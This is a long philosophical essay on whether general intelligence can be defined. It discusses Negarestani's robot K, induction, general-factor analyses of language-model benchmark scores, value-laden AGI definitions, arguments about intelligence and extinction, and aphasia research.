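At the launch, Negarestani argued that piling up learning algorithms could never produce standards for judging whether a belief is justified, and that what matters is how the processes fit together. Hard parochialists could agree with much of this, since they also plan to connect the abilities they reproduce. A difference in quantity can also produce a difference in kind, as when billions of brain cells together recognise a face or follow an argument, which no single cell can do. Negarestani accepts that natural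 processes produce reasoning, so the dispute is about what the combination has to achieve to count as general intelligence.

Negarestani similarly criticizes conservative tests for AGI, which he told Mackay were "conformist counterparts of the parochial concepts of the human" because they use people as they are now as the benchmark. He asks, for example, why an AGI would want to make coffee that tastes good to humans.

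This example fails to distinguish wanting to do something from being able to do it. Someone who cooks for a cat needs some intelligence to find out what it will eat, even without sharing its tastes. The coffee task uses a human standard of taste, but the ability to meet an unfamiliar standard is not specific to humans. The complaint applies better to scores such as the one Hendrycks and colleagues propose, which gives full marks for matching a well-educated adult. Negarestani most values the ability to arrive at new forms of experience. A test of that ability would be much harder to write, because the examiner could not know the answers in advance.

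### The argument against pure induction

In an appendix to *Intelligence and Spirit*, Negarestani argues against purely inductive models of mind, in which thinking consists of generalising from past observations. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman had earlier invented the word "grue" to illustrate one serious difficulty with induction. Something is grue if someone first examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for an emerald dug up in 2031. "Green" looks simpler only to people whose language has a word for it, much as simplicity in Legg and Hutter's formula depends on the reference machine.

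In 1963, Hilary Putnam proved a related result, that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any computable method of predicting the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, we can construct a sequence by checking what the method predicts at each step and writing down the other digit. The method is wrong every time, even though the sequence follows a definite rule and a different program could predict it perfectly.

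Like the no-free-lunch theorem, these arguments show that a learner needs assumptions that its observations can't supply. They don't show that the assumptions must come from language or debate, since evolution could supply them, as Chollet thinks it did with core knowledge. People don't escape either problem by reasoning together. Goodman thought that people prefer "green" because they have used the word successfully in the past, but that habit doesn't prove the preference correct. If computers could in principle carry out reasoning, as Negarestani thinks, Putnam's construction would defeat the predictions of a community of reasoners just as it defeats those of a single program.

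In the talk, Negarestani makes a different argument, that statistics alone cannot explain why anything happens. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, and someone who had only the records might conclude that the barometer caused the storm. This is a fair objection to a system that only observes. But a system that can act could push the needle down and see that no storm follows, and it would still be learning by induction.

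He then uses the work of the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann to show how hard it can be to notice a local human assumption. Suppose someone finds a cup of coffee in which the milk is half mixed. Mixed arrangements of the molecules vastly outnumber unmixed ones, so by counting arrangements a physicist can predict that the milk will be more mixed in a minute. But by the same method, the physicist would conclude that it was also more mixed a minute ago, which is false. Boltzmann had obtained a direction in time by assuming that molecules move independently of one another before they collide but not afterwards, which already distinguishes before from after.

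Boltzmann later suggested that the single direction of time might be an illusion caused by our restricted viewpoint. People in Norway and New Zealand both call the direction towards the Earth's centre "down", though their two directions are nearly opposite. In the same way, living things might call "the past" whichever direction in time has the more orderly states. If so, the one-way flow of time, which seems essential to any experience, would be local. Negarestani concludes, more modestly, that nobody can infer what time is like from how it feels, which holds whether or not Boltzmann was right.

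### How K learns to reason

The robot in *Intelligence and Spirit* is a toy model, simple enough that people can see its assumptions and change them. Negarestani calls it K, or Kanzi, which is also the name of a bonobo famous for communicating with symbols. In a review, Triple Ampersand (2019) describes K's progress as an induction into childhood, and Sequence Press lists chapter headings that include "Infant AGI" and "As If Raising a Child".

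Negarestani's method comes from the second part of his 2014 essay, where he asks what something must do to count as reasoning and tries to break that ability down into simpler ones that aren't themselves reasoning. He thinks people who refuse to do this end up treating thought as something mysterious that nobody could ever construct. With K, he works in the other direction, adding one ability at a time.

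K begins with sensors in front of a scene. Following Kant, Negarestani holds that K must first separate what it senses at one moment into items with positions, then retain earlier impressions and connect them with later ones. K can now follow a ball that rolls behind a box, but it does not recognise the impressions as impressions of a ball, because that takes a concept. Negarestani compares the process to building a Lego robot. The blocks have their own shapes and colours, but the builder needs the picture of the finished robot to know which blocks belong together. On this account, any general intelligence needs memory and a point of view in space and time, but these are not enough for thought.

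K's early states are awkward to describe, because words such as "ball" and "behind" express concepts that K lacks. Negarestani admits that he describes these states by analogy with human thought, but he considers this circularity "virtuous rather than vicious". People have no other words for them, and K's interactions with its surroundings already have an order that speakers can later make explicit. As K acquires concepts, the description depends less on analogy.

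K then meets two automata, S and M, who can already speak, and learns from them how to label its own states. When K turns towards a ball, for example, S might say to M, "K sees the ball." K learns to say the same about itself in the same circumstances, and S and M correct its mistakes. Sellars had argued in 1956 that people could learn to report their own thoughts in words they first used to explain each other's behaviour. This reverses the common assumption that each mind first knows its own states by looking inward and then guesses that others have similar ones. If Sellars's account is right, K needs a shared vocabulary to become aware of itself as a thinker.

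Next K learns the difference between how things seem and how they are. For example, K reports a blue ball when a blue lamp is shining on a white one. M switches off the lamp, and K sees that the ball is white. The next time, K says that the ball seems blue. To say this, K must already know what it means for a ball to be blue, and that conditions can mislead an observer. Without this distinction, K could not understand that it had made a mistake when it failed at a task.

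K's sounds may still work like the alarm calls of monkeys, each tied to one kind of situation. A call that means "leopard" can't be used to say that the leopard has gone. To say such things, K has to move from signals to symbols, which it can combine. With ten names and ten descriptions, it can make 100 simple statements. Putting "not" in front of each brings the total to 200, and joining any two of those with "if" and "then" adds another 40,000. K can now represent what is absent, false or merely possible. Negarestani tries to explain how such symbols could arise from sounds under the heading "An Acoustic Experiment in the Production of Symbols".

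Finally, K enters the space of reasons by joining S and M in giving and asking for reasons. Negarestani pointed out at the launch that someone who says a thing is blue is also committed to its being coloured and not red. K must therefore learn many concepts together, along with the connections between them. When S asks how it knows the ball is blue, K can explain what it saw, check the lamp or withdraw the claim. K can now also question what S and M taught it, and no referee decides who is right. According to the review *Reza Negarestani’s Intelligence & Spirit*, he models such dialogue with ludics, a branch of logic in which the mathematician Jean-Yves Girard treats reasoning as an exchange of moves.

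### One route or the only route

A successful design shows that one way of building something would work, but not that it is the only way. The philosopher Stephan Körner raised this objection in 1967 against Kant's argument that all experience must have a certain structure. Körner replied that nobody could prove that a structure is the only possible one without ruling out every alternative, including those nobody has thought of.

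This objection is weaker against some of K's steps than others. Whatever its design, K has to distinguish how things seem from how they are if it is to examine its own mistakes, because doing so partly consists in making that distinction. Whether K needs S and M is much less clear. If a factory assembled an exact copy of K at the end of its education, the copy could answer the same questions and withdraw the same mistaken claims without ever having met another speaker. Negarestani defines intelligence by what it does, so he would have to call the copy a reasoner even though it had never learned from others, though it might still need to be able to answer them.

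S and M also speak before K arrives, so the story shows how a newcomer might join a conversation but not how conversation began, which is the question Roden put to Brandom. Negarestani offers the start of an answer in the second part of the 2014 essay. He holds that people follow rules in practice before they can state them, as small children take turns before they can explain what a turn is. If every rule had to be stated in words before anyone could follow it, people would need another rule for applying each statement, and nobody could ever begin. This explains how there could be rules without language, but not who first made them count as rules.

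K's education also requires it to order events from earlier to later, but in the next chapter, "Some Unsettling Kantian News, as Delivered by Boltzmann", Negarestani asks whether that order belongs only to a local viewpoint. He can answer that K needs some way of ordering its experience and that the human way is only one example. But then K's story alone cannot show which parts of each step are necessary.

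At the launch, Mackay also asked whether K would need a drive such as sexuality before it could be intelligent, and whether it would have to dream. Negarestani called the question badly framed. He said that people don't know exactly what emotion is, and that it is reactionary to demand from a machine something they can't define. Mackay pointed out that human intelligence developed from blind strivings. Negarestani replied that natural processes can condition an intelligence without steering it.

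The reply about origins is sound, since a trait that helped to produce human reason need not be part of reason. The reply about vagueness would also count against Negarestani, because philosophers disagree at least as much about what reasons and concepts are as about what emotions are. He also does not explain what motivates K to answer S. Something has to make K prefer being right to being wrong, even if it is nothing like a human emotion.

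Negarestani's best general defence is that he never presents the toy model as finished. He says that people learn from such a model by breaking it, and Mackay compares its parts to modules that engineers can swap as the sciences advance. Negarestani also raises the most serious worry himself, which is that if people recognise every intelligence by analogy with their own reasoning, they may be projecting their own image onto the universe. He thinks AI researchers should investigate this far more thoroughly. His answer is to begin openly from the human case and revise it, much as people working on flight began with birds and discarded the feathers.

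On this reading, K's steps are hypotheses about what general intelligence requires. That makes them more useful to researchers, who can look for an animal or build a machine that succeeds at a wide range of tasks without one of them. This reading also weakens Negarestani's case against Land and Roden, because a hypothesis cannot rule out minds in advance.

Negarestani could save the stronger claim by defining general intelligence as the ability to reason, which would make reasoning necessary for it. He comes close to doing so when he separates intelligence from merely intelligent behaviour. But anyone who understands general intelligence as success at many kinds of task would still need to know which tasks a system would fail if it could not reason. The most plausible candidates are tasks with no standard of success set in advance, such as deciding whether a scientific theory explains enough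 to be worth keeping.

### What changes in the 2025 essay

In the Triple Ampersand essay, Negarestani argues that winning a competition doesn't show that the winner deserved to win. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of biology between being selected and being selected *for*. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated it with a toy in which balls fall through layers with smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy has selected green balls, but for their size, not their colour. Likewise, a program might drive out all its rivals because it ran on faster hardware or because its owner could afford to give it away. Its victory wouldn't show that it was the most intelligent, let alone that its decisions were right.

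Negarestani makes this point against Land's preference for selection over argument, and against Le's defence of it. He is right that an outcome is not justified just because it occurred. But success is still evidence of ability when it occurs in many different environments and for reasons that observers can check. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as success of that kind, and the essay does not show that they are wrong to do so.

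Negarestani has also changed his emphasis. In 2014 he described inhumanism as "a force that travels back from the future" and said that humans had no hold over reason's programme of revision. Land's admirers could have described capital in much the same way. By 2025 he insisted that the future has no authority of its own. He pointed out that a creature able to revise its beliefs can produce better errors as easily as better truths, so it needs procedures for catching errors, such as counterargument and repeated experiments, and institutions that maintain those procedures.

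Negarestani argues that if a machine could bind itself by norms, people would owe it recognition and should not treat it as a tool. If it could not, calling it superintelligent would give authority to a mechanism that nobody can question. In his view, current AI models cannot bind themselves by norms. People can describe where a model came from, he writes, but the model has no memory of it, and it projects futures that it "cannot want". He offers no test for telling when a machine has commitments and is no longer just imitating them.

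The essay also contains his most demanding condition, that "intelligence that cannot be rendered intelligible is not intelligence". Suppose a machine designs a drug that cures a disease, and no chemist can work out how it arrived at the design. The lack of an explanation would be a good reason to limit the machine's authority, by testing the drug before doctors use it and not letting the machine decide who receives it. It wouldn't show that the machine had failed to solve the problem. By denying that such a machine is intelligent, Negarestani makes accountability part of what "intelligence" means, which is a judgement about what people should value in a mind.

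## Intelligence as a plural and value-laden concept

Negarestani uses "intelligent" to express approval as well as to describe. Social critics of AGI think the word always does both. Pluralists think it doesn't describe a single ability, because minds can succeed and fail in too many different ways. Both groups deny that general intelligence is a single, neutral, definable quantity. The pluralists' case depends partly on how abilities correlate, which researchers can measure, while the social critics' case depends on what people are doing when they call something intelligent.

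### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who rejects the usual view that AI will progress from narrow skills to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. Schneider describes "savant systems", which are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. AI might become extremely capable in this way without ever acting just like a person, so anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning may wait too long.

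Someone who believed in a single scale of intelligence could accept all of this. A machine might pass the human level with an unusual mixture of strengths, just as every hiker who reaches a summit passes the three-quarter mark, whichever path she takes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the more radical claim that intelligence has no well-defined maximum and no human level on the way to it.

One proposal is to ask how closely a mind resembles our own. An intelligence is "familiar" to the extent that it thinks and acts as we do, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. It can be familiar outwardly, in what it does, but not inwardly, in how it does it. A pocket calculator gives the same answer to 17 × 24 as a careful person but works it out differently. Familiarity also depends on who is judging. A student in a rich Western country may find a neighbour's intelligence more familiar than a hunter-gatherer's,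 and a dog's more familiar than an octopus's.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider it an advantage that the terms refer openly to humans, because this makes people less likely to mistake resemblance to humans for ability. They call AI the strangest intelligence anyone has yet encountered, since it didn't evolve and has none of an animal's needs. That claim is more convincing about AI's inner workings than about its behaviour, because language models learned from human writing and, unlike an octopus, can discuss a divorce or a tax return.

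The case against a single scale is partly that any weighting of tasks would be arbitrary and partly empirical. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single number loses a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". They believe the correlations are weak between species and, following the psychologist Howard Gardner, to some extent among human skills too.

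Strong correlations between abilities would also make the choice of weights less important. Suppose researchers test many systems on language and perception, and rescale the scores so that both have the same spread. They then compute two totals, one that gives language 70 per cent of the weight and perception 30, and another that does the reverse. If the two abilities are unrelated, the totals have a correlation of 0.72, and many systems change rank. If the abilities have a correlation of 0.73, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.95, and the two rankings are nearly the same.

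### A general factor in language models

The figure of 0.73 comes from *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), which analysed real models' test scores as psychologists analyse people's scores on a set of mental tests. For the version published in 2024, Ilić and Gignac collected scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The twelve tests covered common sense, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge such as law and medicine. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in scores, and larger models tended to score higher on it.

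*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a similar result from principal-component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then repeats the process for sums uncorrelated with those already found. Epoch AI used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first component captured about half the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it.

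Epoch's next component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at multi-step computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Three analyses from 2026 also found one dominant component. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, followed models from 2019 to 2025. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a larger set of models, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examined leading models at a single point in time.

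| Source | Data | Variation captured by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of people | Varied sets of mental tests | 40–50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *One Capability or Many?* | Snapshot of leading models | 79% |

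The percentages are only roughly comparable because the methods, tests and models differ, but none of these results fits the idea that abilities are nearly unrelated. Ilić and Gignac also cite studies that found a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer.

### What could produce the factor

A large general factor can appear without any general ability. If a psychologist gave the same tests to people aged 3 to 30, almost every score would rise with age, and vocabulary would correlate with skill at catching a ball. Similarly, as Epoch AI notes, language models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between tasks.

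Krakauer tested how much of the pattern is explained by progress over time. He estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose and looked only at how far each model was above or below that trend. The first component still captured 77 per cent of the variation, down from 90. This result and the snapshot in *One Capability or Many?* both indicate that progress over time is only part of the explanation.

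Krakauer thinks the general factor has started to break up as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent for those released after September 2024. The later group contained only four models, which he accepts is too few to confirm a second factor. After removing the first component from the five-benchmark data, he also found that most remaining correlations were negative, which he takes as a sign of hidden specialisation.

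Most of that result follows from arithmetic. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the component, so after it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. Five such remainders would have an average correlation of about −0.25 even if no ability came at the expense of another, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The benchmarks that still varied together, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, are more informative.

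The choice of tests can also create a factor. Giving people ten vocabulary tests, for example, would produce a very strong factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, scores on American and European history had a correlation of 0.97, and no test involved spatial ability. They had also dropped questions from some tests if generally stronger models did no better on them than weaker ones, which makes scores within a test more consistent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes its own strong factor partly to a flaw in current benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. But similarity of subject does not fully explain the correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 for those in the same category.

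Even if scores on varied tests were correlated, the cause would remain uncertain. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) points out that factor analysis can show that a common cause would explain the scores, but cannot rule out other explanations. Countries that win many Olympic medals in swimming, for instance, also tend to win many in cycling. Large, rich countries can pay for both, even though swimming practice doesn't produce cyclists.

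Epoch AI describes the same two possibilities for language models. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers who improve it improve everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want all of them and the leading companies can afford to provide them. Benchmark scores would look similar in both worlds. Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

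A test that no developer had prepared for would help to decide between these explanations, but nobody outside the companies knows what their models were trained on. A more direct experiment would be to train a model on one skill and see which other skills improve. Ilić and Gignac are similarly cautious about the cause. They call their factor "artificial general ability" because the models may have learned the tested material without being good at new problems.

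This evidence counts against the pluralists on one point. Among language models, abilities measured by the usual tests correlate strongly enough for a single score to be informative, and reasonable changes to how the tests are weighted will not alter that score much. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that some equally plausible measure will always give a very different result is too strong for such comparisons.

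It holds up much better for comparisons between kinds of mind. We learn nothing about crows or octopuses from a factor that ranks people or language models. Correlations also don't depend on average levels. If every model scored 30 points higher on arithmetic, no correlation would change, but the models' abilities would become more uneven by human standards. Language models can therefore have a strong general factor and still have a mix of abilities unlike a person's.

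### Describing and praising

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls a firefighter brave is describing how she faces danger and also admiring it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that "intelligent" works in the same way, and that definitions of AGI therefore contain judgements about which abilities are worth having and which machines are worth building. Their taxonomy identifies the points at which people make these judgements, including the following:

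- **Economic value.** The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed a test in which a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within months.
- **Physical skill.** Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should enter an unfamiliar American home and make coffee.
- **Process or outcome.** Some definitions require humanlike thinking, while others count only results.
- **Individual or group.** Most tests assess one system working alone, but Bostrom also compares machines with the combined intellect of humanity.
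- **Means or ends.** Many definitions count success in reaching goals but not the ability to judge whether they are worth reaching.

These choices affect which systems count as intelligent. A highly capable trading program without a body could pass Suleyman's test and fail Wozniak's, and a domestic robot could do the opposite.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also examine definitions that start out as neutral conventions. *Levels of AGI* offers a common language for comparing systems and measuring progress, but it leaves out physical tasks without explaining why. It also rejects Suleyman's test partly because pursuing it might encourage unsafe systems, which is a sensible concern but a judgment about what people ought to build.

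The same argument applies to Legg and Hutter's formula, which measures how much reward an agent collects but not whether it asks if the reward is worth having. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think researchers who adopt such a definition will tend to build machines that serve their designers' goals and cannot question those goals.

The argument shows that values affect which quantity people choose to measure, but not that the measurement itself depends on values. Doctors measure blood pressure because they care whether patients live, but a cuff gives the same reading whoever is using it. Values also affect which readings doctors consider too high. Legg and Hutter could say that they are measuring the ability to reach goals without judging whether it is good. They would then have to give up much of what the name "intelligence" suggests to readers, including that more of it is better.

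In a 2025 position paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's overall goal. They say that the shared term makes people seem to agree on a goal when they don't, and that makers can put off deciding what a tool is for when it seems general. They recommend pursuing several specific goals instead, chosen with help from a wider range of people. This is good advice for a hospital that wants software to read X-rays. If the field needs one unifying goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings", but people could disagree about that at least as much as they do about AGI.

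### What a bad history proves

The philosopher Stephen Cave argued in 2020 that people have long used intelligence to justify ruling over others. Men claimed to be more rational than women, and colonisers more rational than the people they conquered. In the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries, eugenicists gave such rankings the appearance of science. Cave thinks this history still affects debates about AI, because people who assume that the more intelligent are entitled to dominate will naturally fear a machine more intelligent than they are.

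In 1999 the literary scholar Katherine Hayles made a related argument about ideas of the posthuman. She argued that people who imagined copying a mind into a computer thought they were moving beyond the human, but kept liberal political theory's picture of a human as an independent individual who owns himself and happens to have a body. OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems" may rely on the same picture. On Hayles's account, this kind of autonomy may not be typical of humans, who depend on each other and on their tools.

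Neither this history nor the thickness of the concept shows that intelligence isn't real, though critics often draw that conclusion. Nineteenth-century scientists measured skulls to rank races. The rankings were false and did great harm, but the skulls did have volumes that could be measured. A concept's history is a reason to check who chose the tests and who benefits from the results, and it can explain why a mistake went unnoticed for so long.

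Ordinary usage and the taxonomy of AGI definitions both give good support to the claim that people usually praise something when they call it intelligent. This claim is also compatible with measuring intelligence, as the example of blood pressure shows.

A better argument that tests measure nothing is that they are circular. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test, and *Unsocial Intelligence* repeats the complaint that psychologists can only check one intelligence test against another. But test scores also predict people's success at school and work, as Krakauer notes. Critics can answer that schools and employers reward the same skills as the tests, or choose people by similar tests. The scores would then be less impressive, but they would still measure something.

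Disagreement among experts doesn't settle the matter either. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) finds no stable definition of intelligence in neuroscience, cognitive science or AI, where researchers use different and often incompatible accounts. They may be measuring different things under one name, which is close to the pluralist view. The evidence supports this much better than it supports the conclusion that they are measuring nothing.

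### Whose reason is universal?

The argument from history also threatens Negarestani's inhumanism, which relies on a reason that belongs to no particular group. An essay in the journal Glass Bead, itself sympathetic to inhumanism, uses two Black writers to explain the objection. In *Black Skin, White Masks*, the psychiatrist Frantz Fanon describes how scientists reluctantly conceded that Black people were human and had the same anatomy as white people. Reason seemed to have prevailed, but white people who accepted the general principle still didn't treat Fanon as an equal when they met him.

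Fanon's complaint leaves open the hope that people might one day apply the principle properly. The scholar Frank Wilderson rejects that hope. He argues that the category of the human can be defined only by contrast with an excluded group, and that Black people have been that group since slavery. If he is right, extending the category to everyone would not repair it.

The rationalist reply comes from the *Xenofeminist Manifesto*, a feminist defence of reason and technology. It says that feminists who call reason masculine by nature "concede defeat", because they give their opponents the best tool for exposing injustice. It treats men's dominance of science as a reason for women to take it over. The Glass Bead essay gives a cautious answer to whether the same reply works for race. Science has helped to cause racial violence, but racial hierarchy has no scientific basis, and people can use reasoning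 to expose the pseudoscience behind it.

This is a good answer to the charge that reason belongs to the people who have most often claimed it. It is less effective against Fanon, whose opponents had already lost the argument. Giving reasons works only if other people listen. Before the Civil War, many American states did not let Black people testify against white people, so a Black witness with a conclusive case could have been unable to present it. Negarestani's robot, K, never faces this difficulty, because its two teachers treat it as a speaker from the start. Negarestani can say that such exclusions are failures to reason properly, but he needs to explain how a community that makes them would discover its mistake. His later emphasis on institutions that catch errors begins to answer this.

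Wilderson's claim is harder to assess in these terms. As the essay presents it, his argument is mainly about stories in the humanities in which anyone who suffers can in principle be redeemed. He could be right about those stories without showing that every definition of a reasoner must exclude someone.

### Is general intelligence worth having?

Most of these critics ask who counts as intelligent, but Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, asks whether intelligence is overrated. He begins with the case in its favour. Humans have settled every continent, eradicated smallpox and grown to a population of more than eight billion. Intelligence may also benefit other animals, since bird species with relatively large brains have lower death rates.

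But *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million and cyanobacteria at least 2.7 billion. When an asteroid wiped out about three quarters of all species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, or live in burrows or water. Humans have also acquired several ways of destroying themselves in their short existence. Klotz calls this the "existential risk paradox" and thinks no other survival strategy produces it. He limits his claim to survival and accepts that intelligence may be valuable in other ways, as a means to people's ends or for its own sake.

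The comparison of lifespans is unfair because it sets one species against whole groups. No single species of horseshoe crab has lasted 450 million years, and humans belong to a group, the mammals, that has lasted about 200 million. Klotz also picks out the longest survivors. Many species without general intelligence have died out, so lacking it does not ensure survival. He cites a study that found larger-brained mammals at greater risk of extinction, partly because they have fewer young. But much of the present danger to mammals comes from people, so the finding may reflect the risks of living alongside humans more than those of having a large brain.

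Klotz's evidence from mass extinctions also comes from animals that could not have seen an asteroid coming. He calls it speculative to suppose that a more intelligent species would do better. That became less speculative in 2022, when NASA deliberately changed the orbit of a small asteroid. But we have only one species to judge by, so nobody can say whether general intelligence helps or harms survival in the long run, and Klotz is right that people who assume it helps have not established it.

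His argument is also hard to reconcile with his own definition. He describes intelligence as an evaluation of how something behaves in a situation and denies that it is a property of the thing itself. Yet he treats it as a trait that humans have and crabs lack and that has consequences for a species.

Klotz concludes that those who want to build AGI should have to show that the risks are manageable, because even a machine with good values would inherit the danger. The argument holds only if the danger comes from intelligence itself. Building nuclear arsenals took both physics and rival states that wanted them, and rivalry may be specific to humans. Climate change supports Klotz's argument better, since nobody set out to cause it. People found a powerful source of energy long before they understood its effect on the atmosphere, and any mind that can act faster than it can foresee the results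 could make the same kind of mistake.

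## Whether general intelligence needs language and a community

Eradicating smallpox required villagers to report cases, officials to check the reports, and earlier generations to develop a vaccine and pass it on. Much of what Klotz counts as the success of human intelligence depended in this way on people sharing information and correcting each other's mistakes. Land can accept this as a fact about humans, but Negarestani holds that nothing could become generally intelligent without a language and a community.

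### What the claim covers

Negarestani thinks a mind can acquire concepts, and learn that the world can differ from how it appears, only if it has a public language and other speakers who correct it. Le calls these two conditions "sociality and semantics". Negarestani doesn't think every intelligent act needs words, and he accepts that animals and algorithms can solve problems.

K, the robot in Negarestani's thought experiment, had to learn both when to call a thing blue and what follows from calling it blue. Even a camera that reliably beeps at blue things has only the first ability.

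The language doesn't have to resemble a human one. Negarestani expects artificial languages to surpass natural ones in grammar and meaning, so a machine that used no nouns or verbs might still meet the condition.

The best-known argument for a condition of this kind comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation returns. Nobody else can check whether it is the same sensation, and the man can rely only on his own impression. There is therefore no difference between his using "S" correctly and merely thinking that he does.

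The argument works best for private sensations and is weaker for beliefs about the world. A woman who forages alone and believes all red berries are edible will find out she was wrong when one makes her ill. Triple Ampersand's *Stupidity & Geist* (2019), a review of Negarestani's book, contrasts his account with predictive processing, the theory that perception works by reducing errors in the mind's predictions. The reviewer notes that experiments support the theory and that it describes individual minds. Predictive processing is therefore at least one serious account of how a mind could correct itself without a community.

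Negarestani could reply that the forager can learn from her illness that something went wrong, but not what. She may have misjudged the berries, drunk bad water or forgotten what she ate. A companion who remembers the day differently could help, but she could also test the berries herself by eating one a week later and drinking only rainwater. She needs a check that doesn't depend on her first impression. Other speakers are a very good source of such checks, but not the only one.

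A mind might need language or a community without needing both. Watumull argues in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* that language creates thoughts and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. If he is right, even a solitary mind might need a language. Animals can cooperate without language, though, as wolves do when they hunt in groups.

The claim is also ambiguous about when a mind needs language and a community. It might need them to acquire concepts but not to keep using them. For example, an exact copy of K might be able to use K's concepts without ever having met another speaker. Most of the available evidence is about one stage or the other.

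### Who is generalising from humans?

Negarestani accuses antihumanists of projecting unexamined human traits onto machines. Le makes the same accusation against Negarestani, writing that he "anthropomorphizes the space of possible intelligences" by treating the human way of settling questions as the only one.

Land's main example is Bitcoin, which he connects with a puzzle in computer science called the Byzantine Generals' Problem. Several generals must agree on a plan but can communicate only through messengers, some of whom may be traitors. Sending more messages doesn't obviously help, because a message about whom to trust may itself be false. Bitcoin's proof of work gives each message evidence of its own reliability. Land concludes that Bitcoin creates agreement among parties with no prior reason to trust each other, whereas philosophers like Negarestani start with a community and don't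 explain how one could form.

That is a fair complaint about Negarestani's starting point, and Roden makes a similar one, but it doesn't show that Bitcoin is intelligent. The ledger settles the order of payments and doesn't generate new questions. It has no way to assess whether the electricity it uses would be better spent on something else, or whether a rule that worked last year has become harmful. People dealt with the unwanted coins of 2010. General intelligence includes success at new tasks, so Bitcoin, like a bathroom scale, counts only against the view that every reliable way of settling a question requires discussion, which Negarestani doesn't hold.

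Besides connectionist networks, Le appeals to Negarestani's own claim that human thought combines many methods, which Negarestani makes in arguing that induction alone can't produce general intelligence. Le answers that if intelligence is a combination of methods, there could be other combinations, including some in which nobody gives reasons. This makes such minds conceivable but doesn't supply an example of one that succeeds at a wide range of tasks.

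Negarestani and Mackay discuss a further objection to Land. Negarestani asks why Land cares so much about which agents help or hinder capital if capital is an intelligence that doesn't depend on agents. The two positions are in some tension, but Land could be like a football supporter who wants his team to win and knows that his cheering makes little difference.

Natural selection is a better example for Land's defenders. It has produced wings, eyes and immune systems that recognise molecules the animal's ancestors never met. It has adapted organisms to deserts and the deep sea. Its solutions also create new problems, as when faster prey favour faster predators. It worked without language for billions of years before it produced humans.

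One objection to counting natural selection as generally intelligent is that it has no goals, so observers have to supply the tasks at which it succeeds. Another is that it is extremely wasteful. Chollet would give it a very low score because he counts experience against a learner. But anyone who excludes natural selection for these reasons is adding agency or efficiency to the requirements for general intelligence. Neither requirement involves language, so Negarestani would still have to show that an efficient agent needs it.

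### Adults who lose their language

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often a stroke. If people think in language, severe aphasia should also impair their thinking. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Agrammatic but numerate* with three men who had extensive damage to the left side of the brain and could no longer form or understand ordinary sentences.

Varley and colleagues chose tasks in grammar and arithmetic that both seem to require attention to order. "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man" contain the same words, and only their order shows who died. Likewise, 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers but have different answers. When the men had to match such sentences to pictures, they scored between 32 and 49 out of 100, where guessing would give about 50. They scored between 35 and 40 out of 40 on paired subtractions, and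 between 34 and 38 on paired divisions.

The three men could also work with brackets, which resemble clauses inside sentences. Ignoring the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and working from left to right gives 24 instead of 6. The men each solved between 43 and 52 of 64 such problems, and only seven of their combined errors came from working left to right. When asked to keep writing larger numbers without reaching a fixed limit, one man wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995 and 2.997. He had been a university professor with advanced mathematical training, but the other two had no more than about ten years of schooling.

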